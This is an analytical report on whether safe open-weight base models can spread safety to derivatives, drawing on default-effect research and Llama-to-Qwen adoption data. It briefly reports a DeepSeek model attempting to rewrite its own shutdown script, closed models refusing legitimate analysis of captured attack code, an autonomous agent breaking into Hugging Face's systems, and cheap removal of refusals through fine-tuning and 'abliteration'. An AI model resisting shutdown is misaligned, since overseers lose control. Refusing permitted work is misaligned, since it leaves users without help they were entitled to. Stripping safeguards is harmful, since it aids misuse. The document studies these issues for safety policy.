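# Releasing safe open-weight base models to shape what others build

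## How a released model could set a norm

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight, while the public can use Anthropic's Claude only through a hosted service. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want their own model adapt a released one. Some developers and researchers think this practice could help spread safety. A strong, well-documented open model made safe through its training could become a common starting point, and builders would then carry its safety into whatever they make. Other developers might also copy the methods behind it.

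Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, calls an open-weight model "open source" only if its training data and code are also released. Most well-known models don't meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. This matters for a model's influence because developers can build on its weights without knowing how it was trained, but they can hardly copy a training method that nobody has published.

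### From base model to derivative

Take an invented company, Larkdesk, with eight employees and a contract to answer customers' messages for a chain of furniture shops. It needs a model that knows the returns policy and keeps a civil tone. Somebody else has already done the expensive part. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer has the model predict text across a corpus of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to the evidence that Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review. In post-training the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. Larkdesk downloads the result and uses it as its base model, which means simply the model a builder starts from. (Engineers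 also use "base model" more narrowly, for a model before any instruction training.)

Larkdesk can now fine-tune the model by training it further on 20,000 old conversations about late sofa deliveries, which changes the model's weights. It can save money by instead training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model without changing the originals. It can merge its model with another, for instance by averaging the weights with those of a version that writes good Portuguese. Before installing the model on the shops' own computers, it will probably compress it through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Any of these versions that Larkdesk publishes is a derivative.

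On Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, every model can have a model card, a page that documents its training, uses, limits and tests. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how an uploader names the base model in a field at the top of the card. The site then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. These entries make up the model tree, the record of which model came from which. The tree is incomplete because an uploader can leave the field blank, and a developer can choose not to share its model at all, as Larkdesk may well do.

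### Safety inside and outside the weights

A customer will eventually ask Larkdesk's chatbot for something harmful. Developers have mostly dealt with such requests by training the model to refuse and by adding filters, separate programs that screen what goes in and what comes out. Downloading a model's weights does not include the filters. Even when a developer publishes a filter alongside its model, Casper and colleagues note, a user can trivially disable it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek acknowledges the problem in a December 2026 policy. The guardrails on its own service do not come with the weights, so the company will test without them every model it plans to release openly. Even if Larkdesk has no wish to avoid filters, its chatbot will lack one unless Larkdesk decides to install it.

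A model's refusals are released along with its weights, but removing them is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and another that degraded a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless data. The second result should worry Larkdesk more, because all of its data is harmless and fine-tuning on it could still make the model less safe.

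A safe-by-construction baseline is a released base model whose safety comes from its training data and process rather than from filters added around it. The phrase does not imply a mathematical guarantee. Some developers limit what the model knows by removing chosen material before pretraining. The idea behind *Deep Ignorance*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, is that a bomb-maker will get little help from a model that never learned how bombs are made, even if it never refuses. Other developers shape how the model behaves. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. The team built SafeLM, a small model family, partly on harmful web text that they had rewritten into refusals and moral lessons. Geodesic Research pretrained models on synthetic text about well-behaved AIs. It reports that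 the effect persists through post-training and recommends that other laboratories also pretrain on such text. Larkdesk's finished model needs separate tests of whether it knows how to make a bomb and whether it would help someone make one.

### Norms, defaults and legal duties

Philosophers use "norm" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it means whatever most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Without those expectations, they would stop. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but isn't a norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not their neighbours do.

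Model builders do much of what they do regardless of what their peers expect, just as people brush their teeth. If Larkdesk starts from Qwen because the tutorial it found does, that is a default effect, the tendency of people to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. A norm would exist if developers removed dangerous biology from their training data partly because they expected their peers to do so, and expected criticism for leaving it in. A legal duty is different because a court or regulator can enforce it whatever anyone expects. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between model cards, which inform, acceptable-use policies, which set norms, and licences, which bind. It adds that permissive licences such as Apache and MIT leave little room for restrictions on use. A developer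 that releases a safe model under such a licence therefore cannot oblige Larkdesk to keep it safe.

A safety property can spread just because developers keep the base model's defaults, and the resulting models are no less safe for that. But the gain lasts only as long as the base model stays popular. A norm among developers would be more valuable because it would outlive any one model, but it is also harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that people cannot deliberately rewrite norms as they can laws, although it also cites cases in which new norms formed quickly among strangers. Developers of open models have little to build on so far. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer uses its own judgment to decide whether to release a model, without shared standards.

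### Uptake, retention and imitation

A safe release can change what others build by three routes. Uptake is the share of new derivatives that builders make from a given base model. Retention is the share of a model's derivatives that still have a given safety property. Imitation is the adoption of the practice by other developers in their own base models. Simple arithmetic connects them. Write u for a base model's uptake and r for its retention. The prevalence P of the property among all new derivatives is then the sum, over all base models, of one times the other:

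P = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + … + uₙrₙ

For a base model that never had the property, r is just the share of its derivatives whose makers put the property in themselves.

Now a developer releases a safe base, with uptake u(safe) and retention r(safe). Its users would otherwise have started from something else, and r(displaced) is the average retention of the bases they gave up. Prevalence changes by

ΔP = u(safe) × [r(safe) − r(displaced)] + the sum of uⱼ × Δrⱼ over the other base models

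The sum at the end represents imitation. Each uⱼ is another base model's uptake after the released model has taken its share, and Δrⱼ is how much the release changed the other model's retention.

A hypothetical example compares direct uptake of the safe base with imitation by a dominant developer. Suppose 5% of new derivatives are built on the safe base and 90% of those keep its safety property, compared with 20% for the bases it displaces. The share of all new derivatives with the property rises by 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.20), or 3.5 percentage points. Suppose instead that one dominant base accounts for 69% of new derivatives, and its developer copies enough of the method to raise retention by just 10 points. The gain is 0.69 × 0.10, or 6.9 points, nearly twice as much, without any builder switching bases. The safe base would need almost 10% of new derivatives to match that through uptake alone.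 If ordinary fine-tuning cut its retention from 90% to 40%, 5% uptake would add only one point.

r(displaced) is easy to get wrong because it depends on what the builders who switched would otherwise have produced, and a model advertised as safe may attract the careful ones. If 80% of their derivatives would have had the property anyway, the 3.5 points shrink to half a point. Counting derivatives also doesn't measure use. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's own survey of summer 2026. The same calculation can weight each derivative by its downloads, but a few popular models will then determine the result.

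### The case for the strategy, and the doubts

The best argument for the strategy is that if one developer cleans the training data once, every downstream builder benefits by default without having to know about it, including those like Larkdesk that have no safety team. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* likewise gives the model's provider primary responsibility for filtering training data, and those who adapt the model secondary responsibility. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory with two open models of its own, calls safe open-weight models public goods in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, partly because outsiders can inspect and revise the choices their makers built in. Once anyone can download a model that is both filtered and competent, rivals will also find it harder to claim that filtering ruins models.

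Meta's release of LLaMA is a precedent of sorts. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) treats it as a natural experiment and counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for safety research. Several of the studies' tools later moved into proprietary models. So a popular open model can attract research, but a count of papers cannot show whether builders inherit safety from it. Developers want this kind of influence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the models as part of a commitment to "raising safety standards across the ecosystem". In the companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also says it hopes its testing method will spark broader research.

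However, builders may choose a model only for its capability. Larkdesk will ask how well a model answers, what it costs and whether it runs on the shops' computers, and a safe model that loses on those counts won't be adopted, however good its retention. EleutherAI likewise writes that filtering can spread widely only if it has minimal effect on unrelated knowledge. A safe model would also face strong competition. Builders have made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Still, a model doesn't have to be large to be popular. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1%, 华尔街见闻 reports. SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters, which makes it much closer in size to the most downloaded models than to frontier models.

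Fine-tuning may also erase the base model's safe properties. Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, and that the best post-training defences have lasted only several hundred steps when outside testers attacked them. This nearly rules out relying on a safe base to stop a determined attacker. To set a norm, however, the properties only have to survive ordinary fine-tuning by companies like Larkdesk, which is training on complaints about sofas and isn't trying to remove safeguards. Partnership on AI notes that fine-tuning can make a model either safer or less safe, so retention under ordinary use should be measured separately for each property.

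The release itself might also do harm. A model good enough to attract builders will also attract people who would misuse it, and its developer cannot take it back. Petropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, copies whose makers have removed the model's refusals. Thinking Machines judged its models safe to open largely because comparable ones were already available for download, and it expects that judgment to change as its models approach the frontier.

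Making the safe base model more capable improves its uptake, but also means it could do more harm if the developer is wrong about its safety. A developer can avoid this tradeoff only by removing the dangerous abilities while keeping the useful ones, which Thinking Machines calls an open research question. The tradeoff hardly arises for a model too weak to be dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows that in such cases the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk.

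### Telling influence from coincidence

If safety properties become more common after a safe release, the release may have played no part, since developers read the same papers, answer to some of the same regulators and react to the same incidents. Casper and colleagues provide a baseline, having read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded language-model families of 2025, as of that October. The developers of six said at least something about curating data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance, a safeguard's ability to withstand further training or editing. Repeating the count later could show whether reported practices have changed, though developers may do more than they report.

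Showing that a release influenced other developers requires a trace back to it, such as a reused classifier or dataset, or a citation where a developer explains its choice. The case is stronger if developers with good reason to study the release changed more than those with little. Measuring uptake depends on knowing what builders would have picked otherwise, and the cleanest way to find out is an experiment that varies which option people see first. Retention can be tested by running the same fine-tuning on two models that differ only in their pretraining data. EleutherAI trained matched models of this kind so that it could make causal claims about filtering. Surveys of real derivatives are harder to interpret. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models and then selected mainly from the well-documented ones, whose makers may be more careful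 than most. Before the outcome is called a norm, there should also be signs that people expect the practice, such as reviewers asking about a missing test.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss may have influenced DeepSeek's new release policy. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek announced that every open-weight release will need its own approval, and that it will measure each candidate against the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had also compared a version of gpt-oss, with its refusals trained away, with existing open models. But DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework by two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The policy also came about a week after Concordia reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown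 script, at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. The Chinese framework and this embarrassing test result explain the policy at least as well as OpenAI's example does. A citation of OpenAI's method, or confirmation from someone who helped draft the policy, would be stronger evidence of influence than the similarity between the two companies' methods.

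## What experiments on default settings show

If Larkdesk builds on whichever model its tutorial uses, a safe model could spread just by appearing in the tutorial. Behavioural economists have studied how defaults influence people for decades, mostly in pension plans, organ donor registers and shops. Their experiments show that a default can greatly change what people do, but that some defaults do nothing and some of the large early effects shrink over time.

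### Pensions and organ donors

In April 1998 a large American health-care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement plan into which workers pay part of their salary. Previously, new employees had to sign up. Now they contributed 3% of their pay unless they opted out or chose another rate. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired after the change with those hired in the year before it, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 86% with automatic enrolment and 37% without it.

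The default also affected how much people saved. Among participants hired under the new system, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about 10% of earlier participants chose. Some of them would probably have saved more without the default. Madrian and Shea calculate that about 53% of the new employees would have been at 3% if the default had only drawn in people who would otherwise have saved nothing. The actual figure was 65%, so roughly one employee in eight seems to have accepted 3% instead of choosing their own rate. A safe base model could have the same drawback if builders who would have done their own safety work decide that the developer has already done enough.

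The best-known study of defaults is about organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting, while in opt-out countries at least 86% did. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues note in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) that teachers often use this comparison to introduce defaults, and that it seems to have influenced several countries to change their laws.

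The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries, a difference of about 16%. Families can object to a donation, and a hospital needs the staff and equipment to carry it out. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that the consent rule is one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services. Counting the derivatives of a safe base model has the same limitation as counting names on a donor register, because the count doesn't show how many of those derivatives are safe.

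### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared opting in with opting out. On average, making an option the default increased how often people chose it by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. Forty-six results showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the option. Chance differences between samples explained almost none of this variation, so someone setting a new default can't expect it to add 27 points.

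Published studies may also overstate how well defaults work, since researchers and journals tend to leave failures unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they warn that their test is unreliable when results vary so much. Other researchers have found serious bias in the wider literature on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis had estimated the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed its data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and cut the average to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they call the evidence for that group undecided. Hardaker, Asanov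 and colleagues (2026) later reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change climate-related behaviour without paying people, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average effect near zero does not mean that nudges fail. The correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, this implies that many negative ones went unpublished. The same data would appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. The objection seems statistically right to me, and Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges may work.

 

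Trials run by governments avoid the problem of unpublished failures. For *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos obtained every trial from two large American "nudge units", teams that test such methods on public services. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication. These figures do not cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the only trial that changed one. They note that defaults tend to have larger effects than the letters and reminders that governments usually test.

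The pension results have a different weakness, because the first studies stopped too early. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. These policies raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6% of income, whereas the methods of the early studies would have put the gain at 2.6%. Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually caught up, and people who left their jobs withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts. Only 43% of employees accepted their first automatic increase. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which used data from more than 100 American plans, likewise found large gains after 12 months but modest ones after 36.

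Much of the pension gain disappeared when people changed jobs. Builders face a similar change whenever a better base model comes out, and counting derivatives only in the first months after a release would not show how they respond.

### Why people keep defaults

Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects: keeping the default saves effort, people take it as a recommendation, and they use it as the reference point for judging the other options.

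The effort of changing a default includes thinking as well as filling in a form. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% top-up from the employer would have. They attribute this largely to the mental effort of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to put off a small effort today even when making it would bring a larger benefit later. Choukhmane's model fits the American and British pension data if switching costs an employee the equivalent of about $250.

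A default can also look like advice. *Default as advice?* reports a Dutch experiment with 1,076 people in which preselecting an option for a pension fund's policies raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points. When the researchers removed the implied advice, the effect fell to 11 to 22 points, so the advice explained some of the effect but not most of it.

The reference-point explanation depends on loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining its equivalent. Someone who already counts as a donor or has a certain pension plan judges the alternatives by what they would lose if they switched.

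To compare the three, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each probably operated in each study. Defaults worked better where the coders saw more endorsement or a clearer reference point. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies had varied how hard it was to switch. The ratings were also rough, after-the-fact guesses, and the reference-point result weakened under a stricter statistical method. So the comparison gives little reason to dismiss effort, especially given the Afghan results.

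### When defaults fail

Defaults affect people least when they already know what they want. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, reviewed the evidence on who responds to nudges and concluded that "people cannot be nudged into something they do not want". Jachimowicz and colleagues suspect that strong preferences also explain why defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices, but they did not have the data to check.

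Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) came closer to a direct test in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, where they changed the default temperature in an office building during winter. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the temperature that people chose by 0.38°C on average. In the working-paper version, they also report that a 1°C cut reduced chosen settings more than a 2°C cut did. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment also responded less. People notice when an office is cold, and those who cared about the temperature turned it back up.

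*Can Indifference Make the World Greener?* (Egebark and Ekström, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the default on printers at a large Swedish university from one-sided to two-sided printing. Paper use fell by 15%, and the effect was still intact after six months. Egebark and Ekström estimate that about a third of all printing follows the default setting, whichever it is.

In four experiments, *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they took longer. Telling people about a default does not seem to weaken it, according to the studies that de Ridder and colleagues reviewed, though most of those used hypothetical choices. So developers of safe models can document what they removed from the training data without expecting the disclosure itself to drive builders away.

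### Two cases from software

Early versions of MongoDB, a widely used database program, accepted connections from any network address and required no password, and many administrators never changed these settings. In the winter of 2016–17, attackers searched the internet for exposed databases, wiped tens of thousands of them and demanded ransoms. Few of the owners can have wanted strangers to read and delete their data, but the database worked, so they had no reason to look at its network settings.

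The company had begun to close this hole in some installation packages in 2014. From version 3.6, in late 2017, every new installation accepted connections only from the computer it ran on unless an administrator changed the setting. Even so, in 2020 one attacker left ransom notes on about 23,000 exposed databases. A new default doesn't change old installations, and an administrator whose application runs on another computer still has to allow outside connections. A safe base model would have the same two limits. It cannot change derivatives that already exist, and builders will override a safeguard that stops their product from working.

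Google moved new Android code to memory-safe languages such as Rust without rewriting most of the existing code. These languages prevent most memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't, while the older languages C and C++ allow them. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google reported that they had dropped below 20%. Google's explanation is that such bugs are concentrated in new code, because engineers find and fix the ones in old code over time.

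Android's adoption of Rust is an encouraging precedent for building safety in from the start, but a weaker one for defaults. Google could decide which languages its own teams used, but the developer of an open-weight model can't decide what builders do with it. Rust's compiler also rejects code that breaks the memory rules, and programmers who want to step outside those rules have to mark the code as unsafe. Fine-tuning has no similar check to warn builders who accidentally make a model less safe.

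### From pensions to base models

None of these experiments studied people who build AI models, so applying their results to Larkdesk is an inference. The main lesson is that how much a default affects people's choices depends on whether they examine the thing it sets. Larkdesk examines some properties of a base model but not others.

A company choosing a base model will examine performance and cost, and may try three or four models on old customer messages before choosing one. Defaults have the least effect on choosers like this, who have firm preferences and take their time. Switching is also fairly easy before fine-tuning begins, and builders as a group have already moved from Llama to Qwen. Preselecting a safe model in a popular tool should therefore raise its uptake only slightly, unless it is about as good as its rivals. The effect may be larger among hobbyists in a hurry, or where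 several models are so similar that comparing them isn't worth the time.

Larkdesk will probably never examine the pretraining data. It has no use for knowledge of dangerous biology in a furniture chatbot and won't notice if the model lacks it. It also can't change the data without training a new model from scratch, which would cost far more than the $250 in Choukhmane's pension model. Larkdesk is like some students in *Nudgeable, to a degree*, an experiment with thermostats in university residences, who kept the default temperature because they did not believe they could change it. Larkdesk would receive the data passively even though it had actively chosen the model, so the default effect should be much stronger for the data.

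Refusals fall somewhere between the two. Larkdesk won't notice that its chatbot declines to explain how to make a bomb, because furniture customers rarely ask. But if the chatbot also refuses to say which chemicals kill bedbugs in a sofa, the shops will complain, and Larkdesk will look for another model or a way to remove the refusals. Builders may start to examine any property they had left alone once it gets in their way, as happened when users rejected Stable Diffusion 2.0, a filtered image model. A safety measure is most likely to stay in place if it causes no trouble in ordinary work.

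Even then, the default effect only means that Larkdesk will not try to undo the measure. A printer left on two-sided printing stays that way, but fine-tuning could still remove a model's safety property without anyone trying to.

The experiment suggested earlier, which varies the option builders see first, could show whether defaults really have little effect on uptake. To test whether builders leave the training data unexamined, researchers could give them matched models, some trained on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and record how many builders check for the missing knowledge or try to restore it. If many did so while working on ordinary products, the distinction between properties that builders examine and those they don't would be much less useful than it seems.

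## How the usual base model moved from Llama to Qwen

Since late 2023, builders of language models have changed their usual base model twice, first from Mistral's models to Meta's Llama and then to Alibaba's Qwen. The speed of these changes suggests that builders readily leave a default, and the reasons for them suggest what a safe model would need to become the next one.

### Counting derivatives

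*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest monthly record. It tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and counts their published derivatives, identified by the base-model tag on each model card. It includes only derivatives with more than five lifetime downloads, which screens out many abandoned experiments, and excludes copies that only repackage a model to run on a personal computer. This is roughly a count of models that somebody trained further, and it has the same gaps as the model tree.

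Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023. Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024, soon after Meta released Llama 3 and 3.1, and then fell to 11%. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, with its main rise beginning with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen as the leading choice as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's odd figures mostly to spam.

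The 69% share also covers only one month, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen's share was at least 40% and grew slowly. With a 40% share, the gain from imitation in the earlier hypothetical example falls from 6.9 points to 4, which is still slightly more than the gain from the safe base.

Total downloads reflected the change later because they include downloads from earlier years. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads only in September 2025, a year after Qwen 2.5 came out. The number of new derivatives is therefore a better early sign that people are adopting a safe model.

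Meta released few models in the year to March 2026, yet Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives, which gives a rough idea of how much habit keeps builders on a model. Some of those builders probably had good reasons to stay, such as tools they had already adapted to Llama. Most of the others left within about 18 months of Llama's peak, so a safe base model that stopped improving would probably lose most of its builders too.

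### Downloads and the people who repackage models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads of every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. It used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. Automated software still inflated the figures for older models. For example, the program vLLM downloads OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses, during routine testing. To reduce this problem, many of the paper's analyses count only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

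The team measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one developer has the whole market and close to 0 if many developers have tiny shares. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as hobbyists and online communities began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, and rose again in 2025 with DeepSeek and Qwen. New derivatives of language models are even more concentrated than downloads. In Lambert and Brand's figures for February 2026, Qwen's 69% share and Llama's 11% are enough to put the index at about 0.49 (0.69² + 0.11²), nearly the same as in a market split evenly between two companies. One developer's decisions about training data could therefore affect a large share of what others build.

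Longpre and colleagues also found a growing role for intermediaries that compress or convert other developers' models to make them easier to run. Three of these groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Downloads of a converted copy of Qwen appear to count toward whoever converted it, which helps explain why Qwen looks so much smaller in this ranking than in the ATOM Report.

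Developers do little of this conversion themselves. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's August report, counts 28,531 Qwen conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published only 54 of them. If Larkdesk looks for a model in an app that reads GGUF files, it will find only models that somebody has converted. Volunteers may not convert a little-known safe model, so its developer should publish GGUF versions at release.

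### Why the totals for Qwen disagree

Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives. That was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models and 4.7 times the total for Llama alone. Builders added 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of the year, so they were choosing Qwen between launches as well as just after them. The total of 170,000 given earlier is higher because it dates from November, after further growth.

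Alibaba's own figure is about twice as high. The company told reporters in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Alibaba may define a derivative more loosely. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model that tags Qwen. Alibaba may also be counting models on other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, contrasts the company's total with the number "on Hugging Face alone". In Rai's report, Alibaba doesn't explain how it counted, so it isn't clear how much each reason contributes.

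The figure of 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months has a similar problem. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, credits it to Hugging Face, while Rai reports it alongside Alibaba's statement. It works out to 500 million downloads a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for February 2026. Growth may explain some of the gap, but comparing the 3 billion with Hugging Face's 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta probably mixes two ways of counting. Anyone measuring a safe model's uptake should take every number from one source that publishes how it counts.

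### Why builders chose Qwen

Capability is the usual explanation for the move. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* gives it as the main reason Chinese models succeeded, as they had led most benchmarks for over a year. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users tend to pick the best model available.

But capability can't explain why builders chose Qwen over other strong Chinese models. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all released models near the top of the rankings, but Interconnects compares their adoption to a rounding error. These companies publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, The AI Wire notes, and few builders can afford to fine-tune models that large. Qwen comes in nearly every size. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked,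 and Qwen leads that group with 44%. So builders seem to want the best model they can afford to run and adapt. A small developer could therefore release a safe model that competes at one size, which is easier than competing with the whole Qwen family.

The licence probably mattered less. Willison (2025) noted that all of Qwen's models had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, whereas Meta makes people accept its conditions before downloading Llama. That may have helped Qwen against Llama, but not against its Chinese rivals, because more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026). Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's earlier success partly to a permissive licence, so Meta's terms can't have put builders off much.

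Frequent releases seem more important. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers lose share quickly when they stop updating their models. Alibaba kept releasing new versions, and its Qwen3.8-27B of August 2026 gained likes faster than any previous model on the site, according to 凤凰网. Meta's Llama 4 came out in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, and did badly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, counting only the ten most-used models each month. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore be due to Meta's failure.

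Tool support may have reinforced Qwen's lead. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face is Unsloth, a community account that publishes copies of models that are compressed or ready for fine-tuning, many of them based on Qwen. Rai describes a cycle in which more users lead to more derivatives, which attract more users. But toolmakers also have good reason to support whatever is already popular, so tool support could be as much a result of Qwen's success as a cause.

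Nobody has separated these causes. A new Qwen release often brought better scores, new sizes and new tools at once, so monthly shares can't show which of them attracted builders. The explanations also come from people who interpreted platform statistics and did not ask builders for their reasons.

### Whether safety was a reason

Neither Interconnects nor Hugging Face cites safety as a reason for Qwen's success. At Interconnects, it comes up only in a comment below the article, where a reader asks whether developers' safety measures affect adoption. The article lists documentation as a secondary factor, along with licences, model sizes and developer engagement. Builders can't have valued documentation of training data very highly, since models with disclosed training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

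Hugging Face's staff also switched models when safety refusals blocked legitimate work, as in the bedbug example. In 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, and the staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured attack code. The AI Wire reports that the models' guardrails blocked the requests, so the staff ran a compressed copy of Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

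Some organisations want more from a model than performance. Hugging Face's spring report notes that Western organisations increasingly want commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models. A safe model from an American or European developer might benefit from that demand even if its users cared mainly about its origin. But the preference has had limited effect so far. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, conversions or other adaptations of Chinese ones.

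### Why gpt-oss is popular but Qwen has the derivatives

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released partly to raise safety standards, shows that a newcomer can still become very popular. Since small models attract far more downloads than large ones, Lambert and Brand devised a relative adoption metric that compares each model with others of similar size:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth most-downloaded model in the same size group b had received at the same age. A score above 1 therefore means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age.

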